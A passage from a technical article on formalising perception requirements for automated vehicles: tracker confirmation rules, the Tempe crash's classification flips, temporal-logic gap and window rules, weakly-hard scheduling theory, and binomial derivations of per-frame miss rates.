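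*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) reuses the figures of nine and five for a different detector, which processes camera images. It also gives no confirmation rule. Its safety calculation treats every missed car in the relevant area as a crash, so an error in the count of 14 would not make the result too optimistic. However, the calculation ignores the benefit of the tracker's coasting.

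### What confirmation costs

Without a confirmation rule, every false detection would immediately reach the planner as an object. *Seg2Track++* (2026) describes false tracks created by false detections as a widespread failure of trackers and adds a validation step to suppress them.

Like the aircraft's counting step, confirmation delays the reporting of real objects. If the tracker requires three consecutive hits at ten frames per second, it reports a car at least 0.2 seconds after the first hit.

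Scattered misses can make the delay much longer. Suppose the stopped car comes into view at the start of the encounter and the detector's outputs are two hits and a miss, repeated four times. These 12 frames contain eight hits but never three in a row. A tracker that requires three consecutive hits would not report the car before the deadline, so four misses would cause a collision. A rule of three hits in any five frames would confirm the car in the fourth frame. But it would also be more likely to confirm a nonexistent object from scattered false detections, so an engineer has to consider both kinds of error when choosing the rule.

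The deletion rule involves a similar choice. If the tracker coasts for longer, the track of a real car survives longer gaps in detection, but so does a false track. If the tracker has confirmed a ghost object and the planner is braking as hard as it can, keeping the ghost for another 0.9 seconds after the last false detection slows the vehicle by a further 2.6 m/s, or about 9 km/h. The tracker may also keep a real car that has already driven out of the way. Engineers therefore cannot make up for a poor detector simply by extending the coasting period.

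### Errors that outlast their cause

The tracker's memory can preserve wrong information as well as correct information. *Fooling Detection Alone Is Not Enough* (Jia et al., 2020) shows that an attacker who falsifies only a few frames can cause tracking errors that last considerably longer than the attack itself. Discarding the memory at the wrong moment can also have serious consequences.

This happened before a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and reconstructed the outputs of the automated driving system. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the collision, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. Its classification changed several times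 between vehicle, bicycle and "other", the category for unknown objects.

Whenever the system changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It treated objects it classified as "other" as stationary, and it usually predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would follow that lane.

| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
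|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 s | other | stationary |
| 4.2 s | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 s | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 s | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | other | stationary, partly in the vehicle's lane |
| 1.2 s | bicycle | in the vehicle's path |

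The system did not recognise that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact. By then it could no longer avoid the collision within its design limits, which capped braking at 7 m/s² and restricted how quickly braking could build up. From the recorded speed of about 72 km/h, the vehicle would have needed roughly 42 metres to stop. It still had about 50 metres 2.6 seconds before impact, so a correct prediction then could have been early enough.

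Keeping the history might not have been enough on its own. The NTSB also found that the design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and that the system suppressed braking for one second after recognising an emergency. The NTSB gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road while she was distracted by her phone. Uber later changed the system to keep an object's history after its classification changed.

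*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, by Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, quotes a description of such a crash and argues that perception metrics should give more weight to changes over time and to consistent classification. Counting misses would have described the Tempe failure poorly. Most of the approach consisted of hits if a hit requires only detecting an object in the right place, but the entire approach was a run of misses if the label must also be correct. Neither count would have recorded how often the label changed, although each change made the system lose the positions it needed to recognize that the woman was crossing the road.

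## Writing the requirement over consecutive detections

Once engineers know how long a miss may last, they need a rule for deciding whether a recorded encounter passes or fails. The rule applies to the sequence of hits (H) and misses (M) for one object, such as H M M H. The stopped car needs more than one rule because its limits depend on the situation. When the car first comes into view, the vehicle has 1.18 seconds to detect it. Once the vehicle is braking, a detector without a tracker is allowed to miss the car at most four times in a row.

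Temporal logic is a compact notation for such rules. It adds operators for time to ordinary logic, and two of them cover most of what a perception requirement needs:

- □ means "always". □ hit is true in a frame if that frame and every later frame of the encounter are hits.
- ◇≤k means "within k frames". ◇≤k hit is true in a frame if that frame or at least one of the next k frames is a hit.

The second operator covers k + 1 frames, because it includes the present one. The formulas below also use ○ for "in the next frame", ∧ for "and", and → for "implies".

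### Five patterns

The table shows five patterns with small numbers. In the window rule, mₜ is 1 if frame t is a miss and 0 if it is a hit.

| Pattern | Example | Formula | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap limit | never more than two misses in a row | □ ◇≤2 hit | H M M H M H | H M M M H H |
| Window rule | at most one miss in any five consecutive frames | mₜ + mₜ₊₁ + … + mₜ₊₄ ≤ 1 for every t | M H H H H M | M H H H M H |
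| Deadline | first hit by the fourth frame | ◇≤3 hit, evaluated in the first frame | M M M H M M | M M M M H H |
| No loss after confirmation | after two hits in a row, never more than two misses in a row | □((hit ∧ ○hit) → □ ◇≤2 hit) | M M M H H M M H | H H M M M H |
| Share of windows | at least 90 per cent of five-frame windows contain at most one miss | passing windows ÷ all windows ≥ 0.9 | nine windows H H M H H and one M M H H H | eight windows H H M H H and two M M H H H |

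For the stopped car without a tracker, the gap limit is □ ◇≤4 hit. With the tracker, the detector may miss the car up to 13 times in a row, but only if a single hit restores a deleted car. A limit of eight consecutive misses keeps a confirmed car on the planner's list under any confirmation rule, because the tracker deletes a car only after nine. This stricter limit rejects some detectors that would have been safe, but it lets engineers change the confirmation rule without rewriting the requirement.

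A gap limit does not control how soon one gap may follow another. In the earlier example of two short braking interruptions, the detector misses the car for four frames, detects it for about 11, and then misses it for two more. The vehicle can then hit the car, although no gap exceeds four frames. A window rule that allows at most four misses in any 17 frames forbids this sequence.

The basic temporal operators provide no way to count misses. "At most one miss in any five frames" is easy to express without counting, because the four frames after every miss must be hits. "At most four misses in any 17 frames" would require a formula that excludes each of the 6,188 ways to place five misses among 17 frames. Engineers therefore usually write window rules using sums.

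The deadline of 1.18 seconds always contains at least 11 lidar sweeps at ten per second, so the rule for the stopped car is ◇≤10 hit, evaluated in the first frame of the encounter. If the tracker needs three consecutive hits to confirm a car, the rule must be ◇≤8 (hit ∧ ○hit ∧ ○○hit). The three hits must then start by the ninth frame and end by the eleventh. Without this change, the earlier strip of two hits and a miss, repeated four times, would pass in its first frame, although the planner would not receive a confirmed detection of the car in time.

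The "no loss" pattern applies a gap limit only after the tracker has confirmed the object. If engineers applied the stopped car's four-frame limit from the start of the encounter, they would require the first detection by the fifth frame, although the eleventh would be soon enough. Combining a deadline with a "no loss" rule matches the actual limits more closely.

A share of windows describes a population of sequences, whereas each of the other four rules is true or false for a single encounter. Before engineers can calculate the share, they must decide which sequences belong to the population and how to weight each one.

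That choice can hide a dangerous failure. Suppose a team records 100 encounters with a stopped car, each 55 frames long. Each encounter contains 51 overlapping five-frame windows, so there are 5,100 in total. If 99 per cent of them must contain at most one miss, 51 windows may fail. A detector that is perfect in 99 encounters but never detects the car in the last one fails exactly 51 windows, so it passes. A second detector misses only two adjacent frames in each of 13 encounters. Each pair of misses makes four windows fail, for a total of 52, so this detector is rejected even though none of its gaps could cause a collision. If the requirement instead counted encounters without a hazardous gap, the second detector would score 100 per cent and the first 99 per cent, which would still just meet a 99 per cent limit.

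### Any misses and consecutive misses

Engineers who schedule computing tasks had a similar problem before neural networks became common in vehicles. A task such as updating a motor's speed has a deadline in every cycle, but many controllers can tolerate an occasional late result. A hard real-time system may never miss a deadline, while a soft one may miss deadlines, usually unpredictably. In *Weakly-Hard Real-Time Systems*, Bernat, Burns and Llamosí (2001) developed a theory of weakly hard systems, which can tolerate a clearly specified degree of missed deadlines.

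*Weakly Hard Schedulability Analysis for Fixed Priority Scheduling of Periodic Real-Time Tasks* gives the practical reason for such limits: many control systems tolerate occasional missed deadlines, but a repeating pattern of late results seriously impairs them. The usual constraint, used in *Budgeting Under-Specified Tasks for Weakly-Hard Real-Time Systems* (2017), allows no more than m misses out of k consecutive executions. Replacing "executions" with "frames" gives the window rule.

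The theory distinguishes a window rule, which limits misses in any positions within a window, from a gap limit, which limits misses in a row. The same distinction applies to the hits in a tracker's confirmation rule. The notation is also ambiguous, because some papers write (1, 5) for at most one miss in five and others for at least one success in five, which allows up to four misses.

Bernat and colleagues also work out exactly when one constraint is harder to satisfy than another. Some simple cases show which perception rules imply others.

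| If a detector satisfies this rule | it also satisfies this one | A strip that satisfies only the weaker rule |
|---|---|---|
| at most one miss in any five frames | never two misses in a row | M H M H M |
| at most one miss in any five frames | at most two misses in any ten frames | H H H H M M H H H H |
| at most one miss in any five frames | at most 20 per cent misses in an encounter of 50 frames | ten misses, then 40 hits |
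| never more than four misses in a row | first hit by the fifth frame | H M M M M M |

If m is smaller than K, a rule of at most m misses in any K consecutive frames also limits every gap to m frames, because a longer gap would put m + 1 misses into one window. The reverse does not hold. A gap limit of g frames permits up to K − ⌊K/(g + 1)⌋ misses in K frames, where the brackets mean rounding down. A detector could therefore miss the stopped car in 44 of the encounter's 55 frames without exceeding a gap limit of four, while "at most one miss in any five" would permit only 11 misses.

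An automaton, a diagram of states with labelled steps between them, can represent such rules without long formulas. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) uses an automaton whose walks produce exactly the allowed strings of hits and misses. Five states are enough for "at most one miss in any five frames". In the starting state, the next frame may be a hit or a miss. A miss leads into a chain of four states that each allow only a hit, and the fourth hit leads back to the start. The same kind of automaton can handle several constraints at once, so it could combine a gap limit with a window rule.

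The notation is easier to apply to perception than the guarantees are. A scheduling engineer can use the tasks' running times to calculate the maximum number of deadlines the computer will miss. A detector's misses depend on what is in front of the sensor, and no schedule limits their number. The computer can also check whether a task finished late, whereas a detector gives no warning when it misses an object.

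### Two published versions of "one in five"

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, wrote requirements for a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Its camera delivers 30 images per second. When the car is 50 metres away, the detector must identify every pedestrian on the crossing or within a metre of it. Under RQ1.1, a more detailed requirement, the detector should not miss an object in more than 1 in 5 frames of a video sequence.

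There are two reasons to write the requirement over consecutive detections instead of single frames. Computing power in the car is limited, so the network may be unable to identify every object in every frame. The component that receives the detections also ignores changes that last only one frame.

Neither reason explains the number five, and the second supports a different rule from the one they wrote. If the next component ignores single-frame changes, the detector must never miss the same object twice in a row, which is a gap limit of one. The strip H M H M H M meets that limit because it contains only single misses, but it breaks the 1-in-5 rule. If "1 in 5" means an average, the strip H H H H H H H H M M satisfies the rule but ends with two consecutive misses, which the next component may not ignore.

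The car's motion does not explain the limit of one frame in five either. Gauerhof and colleagues chose 50 metres as the distance needed to stop comfortably from 60 km/h when the car loses about 20 km/h each second. At that constant rate, braking takes only 25 metres, so the car could travel the other 25 metres at full speed, for 1.5 seconds or 45 frames, before it had to brake. A limit derived from the stopping distance would therefore be much looser.

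Borg and colleagues adapted this requirement for SMIRK, their simulated emergency brake. Their version, SYS-PER-REQ4, applies to "99% of sequences of 5 consecutive images" from a video feed of ten frames per second. In those sequences, the detector may miss any given pedestrian within 80 metres in at most 20 per cent of the frames, or one frame in five. This is the same limit as in the requirement they adapted, but one sequence in a hundred may now exceed it.

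#### Blocks and sliding windows

Both requirements leave open how to choose the groups of five frames. An engineer can cut the recording into separate blocks or slide a window along it one frame at a time. Consider ten frames that form two blocks:

H H H H M, then M H H H H

Each block contains one miss, so both pass. With a sliding window, the result changes.

| Frames | Strip | Misses | Result |
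|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | H H H H M | 1 | pass |
| 2 to 6 | H H H M M | 2 | fail |
| 3 to 7 | H H M M H | 2 | fail |
| 4 to 8 | H M M H H | 2 | fail |
| 5 to 9 | M M H H H | 2 | fail |
| 6 to 10 | M H H H H | 1 | pass |

All the sequences pass with blocks, and 33 per cent pass with a sliding window. The block result also depends on where counting starts. If the recording had begun one frame later, the two misses would have fallen into the same block.

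For the crossing, only the sliding window guarantees that the detector never misses a pedestrian twice in a row, as the next component requires. A rule of at most m misses per block allows up to 2m misses in a row where two blocks meet. Block counting makes sense when the system itself works in blocks. For example, the taxiing aircraft's counting step uses a block of 12 outputs, so a requirement on its input should use the same 12 outputs.

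#### What changed between the two systems

Five frames last 0.17 seconds at the crossing and 0.5 seconds in SMIRK. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, the car travels almost ten metres in that half second. A missed frame in SMIRK lasts three times as long as one at the crossing, although the requirement contains the same fraction.

The reason for tolerating single misses also does not apply to SMIRK. The crossing's architecture has a component that ignores single misses, but SMIRK's description contains no such step between the detector and the brake signal. In SMIRK, one accepted detection triggers full braking. If braking then continues, the strip H M M M M breaks the requirement but does little harm, because the first frame has already triggered the brake. Requiring the first hit within a set time after the time to collision falls below four seconds would match this design's hazard better.

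SMIRK's requirements apply only when the radar reports a time to collision below four seconds. At 70 km/h, a stationary pedestrian is then less than 78 metres away, which is already within the 80-metre limit. The limit therefore excludes a pedestrian only if they are moving towards a fast car.

The phrase "no pedestrian" is also simple only because SMIRK's operating conditions allow at most one. In a crowd of ten, a sequence would fail the requirement if the detector missed any one person twice. A detector could then fail the requirement in busy streets even if it recognised each person as reliably as before. A requirement for crowds has to specify whether to count sequences or pedestrians.

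In both projects, the rule about sequences had little effect on the training data. Gauerhof and colleagues interpreted theirs as a requirement to avoid missed detections, whatever their order, and derived from it a requirement that all pedestrians in the data be correctly labelled. Borg and colleagues marked theirs as unrelated to the data requirements. But clustered misses often have causes that data can address, such as a coat or posture that is rare in the training data.

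Gauerhof and colleagues left testing their rule for future work because they had no software to process whole sequences, although their video dataset identifies each pedestrian from frame to frame. They reported a log-average miss rate, which averages the miss rate over several levels of false detections, of 29.03 per cent for all pedestrians taller than 50 pixels and 46.78 per cent for those between 50 and 75 pixels. Both rates are above the limit of one in five, but they were measured on individual images and do not show how the misses were grouped across frames. Borg and colleagues also set a limit of 7 per cent missed pedestrians within 50 metres. Whether that limit is consistent with their 99 per cent figure also depends on how the misses are grouped.

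### Naming objects across frames

Recording detections as a strip of hits and misses requires first deciding which detections belong to which object. The detector outputs a list of boxes whose length changes from frame to frame. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) explain in *PerceMon* that the temporal logics commonly used for signals such as speed can describe a fixed number of objects, but cannot handle arbitrarily many per frame or compare objects between frames.

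Three related logics fill this gap. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), which Dokhanchi and colleagues introduced in 2018, adds variables for objects and points in time. Its formulas can refer to an object's identity, class and confidence. Spatio-temporal Quality Logic (STQL) adds bounding boxes, so a formula can also compare areas and positions. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) combines TQTL with a logic of regions to form Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL). The notation below is from that paper, with shorter variable names.

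Formulas in STPL use three main devices:

- Freezing a time point. The expression x. stores the current frame under the name x. Later in the formula, F − x is the number of frames since then and τ − x is the number of seconds.
- Quantifying over objects. ∀a means "for every object a in this frame" and ∃a means "for at least one object a". Writing ∀a@x also freezes the frame, so that the object's box and confidence keep the values they had at x.
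- Comparing boxes. σ(a) is the region inside a's box, and σ(a) ⊓ σ(b) is the area that two boxes share. A formula can require this area to exceed a given share of one box, or compare the positions of the boxes' edges and centres.

Freezing values is useful for comparing an object with its earlier self, but it is easy to get wrong. Hekmatnejad and colleagues give an example about a car whose confidence must exceed 90 per cent within 1.5 seconds:

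∃a@x.(C(a) = car ∧ ◇(τ − x ≤ 1.5 ∧ P(a) > 0.9))

Here C is the class, P is the confidence and ◇ without a number means "at some point from now on". Under their definitions, P(a) remains the confidence in frame x, so the formula never depends on the confidence in later frames. Checking the later confidence requires a second variable for the same car in the later frame: ∃b.(b = a ∧ P(b) > 0.9). Their longer formulas use a second variable this way.

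#### One formula in full

Their fifth requirement is closely related to a gap limit. In words, each object in a frame must exist in the next two frames during one second. The formula is:

□ ∀a@x.( new(a) → □((τ − x ≤ 1 ∧ F − x ≤ 2) → ∃b.(a = b)) )

The part new(a) stands for ⊙w ∀c.(a ≠ c). The operator ⊙w means "in the previous frame, if there was one", so an object is new if no object in the previous frame had its identity. The formula can be read in four steps:

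1. Take every frame in turn (□) and every object a in it, and store the frame as x.
2. If a already existed in the previous frame, stop. The formula makes no demand on it.
3. If a is new, look at the frames that follow within two frames and within one second.
4. In each of them, some object b must have the same identity as a.

The second step makes the formula weaker than the sentence. The sentence applies to each object in every frame, but the formula constrains only the first two frames after an object appears. A detector can therefore report an object in three frames, then lose it, and still satisfy the formula.

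Hekmatnejad and colleagues tested the formula on six frames from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. They used detections from a network called SqueezeDet and assigned the identities by hand. The table shows part of the first three frames. It leaves out one car, which the network detected throughout.

| Frame | Identity | Class | Left and right edges of the box, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
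| 0 | 2 | cyclist | 479 to 690 |
| 0 | 3 | pedestrian | 522 to 632 |
| 0 | 4 | pedestrian | 861 to 954 |
| 1 | 2 | cyclist | 493 to 699 |
| 1 | 3 | pedestrian | 877 to 972 |
| 2 | 2 | pedestrian | 511 to 724 |
| 2 | 3 | pedestrian | 911 to 1001 |

There is no frame before frame 0, so all its objects count as new. The frames are 0.04 seconds apart, so the one-second limit has no effect. Objects 2 and 3 appear in both following frames and pass. Object 4 is missing from frame 1, so the formula fails.

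The positions show that the formula fails on the wrong object. The pedestrian on the right, object 4 in frame 0, is still there in frame 1, about 17 pixels further right, but is now identified as object 3. The pedestrian in the middle, who was object 3, has disappeared from the list. If the identities were right, object 3 would have jumped almost 350 pixels in 0.04 seconds. The formula correctly detects a problem, but an engineer relying on it would look for a missed detection where there was none.

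#### When identities are unreliable

Most of the formulas rely on a tracker to give every object a unique identity and keep it, so a requirement on the detector also depends on the tracker. If the tracker changes an object's identity, the formula treats this as one object lost and another found. To test the detector alone, an engineer should take the identities from hand-labelled data.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues offer a fallback that matches objects by overlap instead of identity. Two boxes in different frames count as the same object if they share some area and have the same class. In frame 1, the right-hand pedestrian's new box covers 82 per cent of the old one, so the two match. The middle pedestrian has no match, because the only other box in that area is labelled "cyclist". The formula still fails, but now on the pedestrian who disappeared. Without the class condition, the cyclist's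 box would count as a match and the pedestrian would pass. Engineers face the same choice when they define a hit and decide whether a correct box with a wrong label is enough.

Overlap shrinks quickly as objects move across the image. The right-hand pedestrian's box in frame 0 shares 82 per cent of its area with the box one frame later, 46 per cent after two frames and 17 per cent after three, which is only 0.12 seconds. At ten frames per second, a single miss would leave 0.2 seconds between detections, and the boxes would probably no longer touch. Matching by overlap therefore works worst after a gap, yet checking a rule about gaps requires matching the detections on either side. Two people who pass each other can also overlap and cause a false match.

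Engineers can check in advance whether the frame rate is high enough. Another requirement in STPL is that each newly detected car's box overlap the same car's later boxes by at least 10 per cent for three frames. The six KITTI frames satisfy it, though the only car that stays in view hardly moves in the image.

With reliable identities, a gap limit of four misses becomes:

□ ∀a@x. ◇(1 ≤ F − x ≤ 5 ∧ ∃b.(a = b))

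STPL can express the requirement that every object the detector reports must appear again within the next five frames. It also has an operator for the remainder after division, so it can express rules that count in blocks. *Querying Perception Streams with Spatial Regular Expressions* (2024) uses regular expressions, which describe a pattern by listing its parts in order. A search for two hits (H) followed by at least five misses (M) would need little more than the string H H M M M M M.

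### How a formula goes wrong

A formula can closely match the sentence it formalizes and still accept dangerous behaviour. One common cause is a condition that is never met, since "if a, then b" is true whenever a is false. One requirement by Hekmatnejad and colleagues is that if the detector reports a pedestrian with a confidence above 0.8, the confidence must stay above 0.7 for a second and the pedestrian's box must not overlap with another. The six KITTI frames pass because the highest confidence for any pedestrian is exactly 0.80, so the condition is never met. A less confident detector would pass by a wider margin.

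The same problem can inflate the share of sequences that pass. Suppose a test set for the emergency brake contains 1,000 sequences, of which 200 show a pedestrian and the rest show traffic cones or other objects. If the detector fails in ten of the pedestrian sequences, it passes in 99 per cent of all sequences but only 95 per cent of those with a pedestrian. A test report should therefore state how often the condition applied as well as how often the formula was true.

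A related error is to put "implies" directly after "there exists". To check for smooth motion, Balakrishnan and colleagues require each object's box to overlap with its box in the previous frame by more than 30 per cent. Their printed formula is true if there is some object b in the other frame for which (a = b) → overlap. If that frame also contains an unrelated car, the car can serve as b. Then a = b is false, so the implication is true and the formula is satisfied even if a has jumped across the image. The correct form is (a = b) ∧ overlap. Both of the general templates in the STPL paper, for matching by identity and for matching by overlap, contain the same mistake.

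#### Objects that leave or disappear behind others

The gap formula above requires every reported object to appear again, so it wrongly fails whenever a car drives out of view. It also fails at the end of every recording, because the last frame has no successor. A weak operator, which counts as true when no further frame exists, removes the false failures at the end of recordings, but it would also accept an object that the detector misses in the final frames. A better solution is to define when the encounter ends, for example when the vehicle has stopped, and to record past that point.

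Balakrishnan and colleagues handle departing objects by excluding those near the edges of the image. Their consistency rule requires that any object detected away from the edges with a confidence above 0.8 was also present in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7. Because the rule compares each detection with the previous frame, it reports a gap only when the object is detected again. It also reports a car that emerges from behind a building in the middle of the image, even if the detector found the car as soon as it was visible.

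Occlusion, where one object hides another, needs a similar exception. One requirement in STPL is that if a confidently detected object disappears away from the edges of the frame, another object must be hiding it. The formula tests for this using overlapping boxes. Hekmatnejad and colleagues used it to check the hand-made labels in KITTI's tracking data, where annotators had marked some cars as "largely occluded". They found inconsistent labels in 17 of the 21 recordings.

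When applied to a detector, however, this exception can excuse real errors. If the detector reports a nonexistent object in front of a pedestrian and then loses the pedestrian, the pedestrian counts as hidden and the miss is excused. The vehicle also has the same 0.48 seconds whether the detector failed or a van blocked the view. Engineers may exempt hidden objects when they judge the detector, but they must count those frames as missed when they judge whether the vehicle can brake in time.

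#### Consistency without correctness

Many of these formulas compare the detector's output only with its own earlier output, so nobody has to label the recording. Hekmatnejad and colleagues present this as a major advantage because engineers can run basic checks without knowing what was really in the scene.

Such checks can find real faults. In the Tempe crash, the system kept changing its classification of the woman crossing the road. This motivates one of their requirements, that a new object must receive a class within one second and then keep it. In the KITTI frames, object 2 breaks this rule because it is labelled cyclist, cyclist, pedestrian, cyclist, pedestrian and cyclist. They suggest a less strict version could require the right class in at least four of five frames. Object 2 would fail that too, since only three of any five consecutive labels are cyclist.

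But a detector can satisfy the requirement by being consistently wrong, as it would have done if it had labelled the woman in Tempe as a vehicle in every frame. A false detection that stays in the same place for a whole encounter also satisfies every rule about persistence, overlap and stable classes. If the detector never reports a pedestrian, that person has no identity in its output, so ∀a does not range over them and the formula does not constrain how the detector handles them.

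The STPL examples assume, among other things, that the object detector always detects objects. Taken literally, this assumption excludes the misses that a gap limit is meant to control. To test a gap limit, an engineer needs an independent record of which objects were present. For every labelled object in that record, the detector must report a matching box within the permitted number of frames. STPL allows this because its data can combine a detector's output with the true objects.

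## Working out the miss rate each frame may have

A gap limit or a window rule defines when an encounter fails, but engineers train and test a detector mostly on single images, so they convert the rule into a target miss rate per frame. The usual conversion assumes that misses are independent, meaning that a miss in one frame does not change the chance of a miss in the next. The result depends heavily on this assumption. If misses are independent, the detector on the taxiing aircraft may miss the sign in about one frame in eight. Without any assumption about how misses are grouped, it could safely miss the sign in only about one frame in 8,600.

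### From a window to a single frame

SMIRK's five-frame rule is the simplest example, because it allows at most one miss in five frames. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 7 per cent of frames. The chance of five hits is 0.93⁵, or 69.6 per cent. The chance of exactly one miss, which could fall in any of the five frames, is 5 × 0.07 × 0.93⁴, or 26.2 per cent. In total, 95.8 per cent of sequences pass.

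The same reasoning works for any window. If p is the miss rate, one particular arrangement of i misses among n frames has probability pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ. The number of such arrangements is C(n, i) = n!/(i!(n − i)!). Adding up all the cases with y or more misses gives the binomial formula:

P(at least y misses in n frames) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from y to n

To derive a requirement, an engineer sets the left side to the highest acceptable probability of failure and solves for p.

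SMIRK's five-frame rule allows two or more misses in at most 1 per cent of sequences, so the miss rate must not exceed about 3.3 per cent. Borg and colleagues allow 7 per cent for pedestrians within 50 metres. The five-frame rule covers pedestrians within 80 metres, so the two requirements do not strictly contradict each other. But distant pedestrians are smaller in the image and usually harder to detect, so if misses are independent, a detector that only just meets the 7 per cent limit will almost certainly fail the five-frame rule.

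### Twelve frames and six hits

Pai derives the aircraft's target from the severity of a failed alert. The safety assessment classes the failure as minor, meaning that it slightly reduces the safety margin or slightly increases the crew's work. Aviation guidance allows a minor failure once in 1,000 flight hours. A fault tree, which traces a failure back to its possible causes, gives missed signs a budget of 4 in 10,000 per flight. The assessment assumes two no-entry signs on an average flight, which halves the budget to 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation.

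The counting step examines 12 outputs and confirms the sign if at least six are hits. It fails to confirm a real sign if seven or more are misses, so n is 12 and y is 7. With a miss rate of 0.1, the chance of exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 0.47 in 10,000. Eight or more misses add another 0.03. The total of 0.5 in 10,000 is a quarter of the target, and the miss rate could rise to 0.124 before the total reached the target.

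Pai uses a limit of 0.1 for the miss rate on test images and 0.124 for the true rate over all the images the aircraft could encounter. Nobody can measure the true rate directly, so the difference leaves some room for test images that are easier than real ones.

He also limits the share of misses in a block to 0.187. The expected number of misses plus one standard deviation is 2.24, and dividing this by the 12 frames in a block gives the limit. It has little connection with the safety target. A detector with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 would exceed the limit in 11 per cent of blocks, by missing three or more frames, yet the system still confirms the sign after six misses.

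The original case study was less strict. Pai reports that Dmitriev and colleagues required five hits and allowed a miss rate of 0.19. They used the Poisson distribution, which approximates the binomial when misses are rare, and gave little justification for the choice. With these values, the binomial formula gives 4 failures in 10,000, twice the target. That happens to equal the budget per flight before the assessment halved it for two signs.

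### What a lower threshold costs

The same formula shows how the threshold affects both missed signs and false confirmations. The table assumes that the network falsely reports a sign in 5 per cent of frames, again independently. It also assumes ten outputs per second, which gives 3,000 blocks per hour of taxiing.

| Hits needed in 12 frames | Highest miss rate that meets the target | Blocks per false confirmation | Taxiing time per false confirmation |
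|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.30 | 51 | 1 minute |
| 4 | 0.23 | 450 | 9 minutes |
| 5 | 0.172 | 5,400 | 1.8 hours |
| 6 | 0.124 | 90,000 | 30 hours |
| 7 | 0.083 | 2 million | 670 hours |

Lowering the threshold from six hits to three would allow about 2.4 times as many misses but cause about 1,800 times as many false confirmations. Pai reads slightly higher limits from a graph, about 0.177 for five hits and 0.087 for seven. With five hits and a miss rate of 0.177, the system would fail to confirm 2.4 signs in 10,000, which is just over the target.

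Even six hits may be too few, because the safety assessment also limits false alerts to one in 1,000 flight hours. If an aircraft taxied for 20 minutes on each four-hour flight, a false detection rate of 5 per cent would cause one false confirmation in about 360 flight hours. Requiring seven hits would meet the limit, but the detector could then miss at most 8.3 per cent of frames.

Pai leaves false detections in single images to future work and acknowledges that omitting them makes his requirements too optimistic. His analysis also assumes that nothing else at the airport looks like a no-entry sign. If something does, the network may mistake it for a sign in every frame while it is in view, and then no threshold up to 12 would prevent a false alert.

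### Fourteen misses in 55 frames

Salay and colleagues measure the detector's miss rate and use the formula to calculate how often the vehicle could hit the stopped car, rather than starting from a target. The encounter lasts up to 55 frames, and they treat 14 or more misses as a collision.

They took frames with a car directly ahead from the KITTI driving recordings and divided them into crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 metres, and uncrowded ones. They added a 99 per cent confidence margin to each measured miss rate to allow for chance in the samples.

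| | Uncrowded | Crowded |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Miss rate with margin | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 490 |
| Largest share of scenes | 97.3 per cent | 4.3 per cent |

Weighting the two chances by the shares of scenes gives 9.98 in 100,000, or about 1 in 10,000 encounters. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because both include a margin.

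Crowded scenes contribute almost nine tenths of this result, mainly because the data included so few of them. Salay and colleagues expected the detector to miss more cars in crowds, but it missed slightly fewer. If they had found the same rate in 1,479 crowded frames, the overall figure would have been about 1 in 90,000. The margin has such a large effect because raising the miss rate from 0.067 to 0.110 makes 14 misses about 180 times as likely.

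The result is easier to judge as a distance. Salay and colleagues assume a stopped car at every intersection and an intersection every 500 metres. One failure in 10,000 encounters would then mean one collision every 5,000 kilometres, which no vehicle manufacturer could accept. The true collision rate should be much lower than these assumptions imply, because few intersections have a stopped car at the critical moment and many patterns of 14 misses are harmless.

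Other assumptions make the result too low. With a two-hit confirmation rule, 11 misses can be enough to cause a collision. The chance of at least 11 misses in an uncrowded scene is 1 in 1,100, about 80 times the chance of 14. Most patterns of 11 misses would be harmless, so 1 in 1,100 is only an upper limit on the chance of a collision. The calculation also assumes that misses are independent.

### When misses come together

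A two-state model is a simple way to describe clustered misses. In each frame the detector is either in a hit state or a miss state, and the chance of changing state depends only on the current state. Suppose each miss is followed by another with probability 0.8. The average run of misses then lasts 1/(1 − 0.8), or five frames. To keep the overall miss rate at 10 per cent, the detector must average 45 hits between runs of misses.

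For five given frames in a row, the chance of missing the first is 0.1 and the chance of missing each of the other four, after a miss, is 0.8, so the chance of missing all five is 0.1 × 0.8⁴. The table compares several degrees of clustering at the same miss rate of 10 per cent.

| Chance that another miss follows a miss | Average gap | Five given frames all missed | Seven given frames all missed |
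|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (independent) | 1.1 frames | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.5 | 2 frames | 0.6 per cent | 0.16 per cent |
| 0.8 | 5 frames | 4.1 per cent | 2.6 per cent |
| 1 | whole encounter | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |

In the aircraft case, at least seven misses in a block of 12 frames suppress the alert. If the probability that one miss follows another is 0.8, the detector would miss all of the first seven frames in 2.6 per cent of blocks, which is more than 100 times the target. Including every other arrangement with at least seven misses raises the figure to 5.7 per cent. To meet the target with this much clustering, the detector could miss at most about one frame in 2,600.

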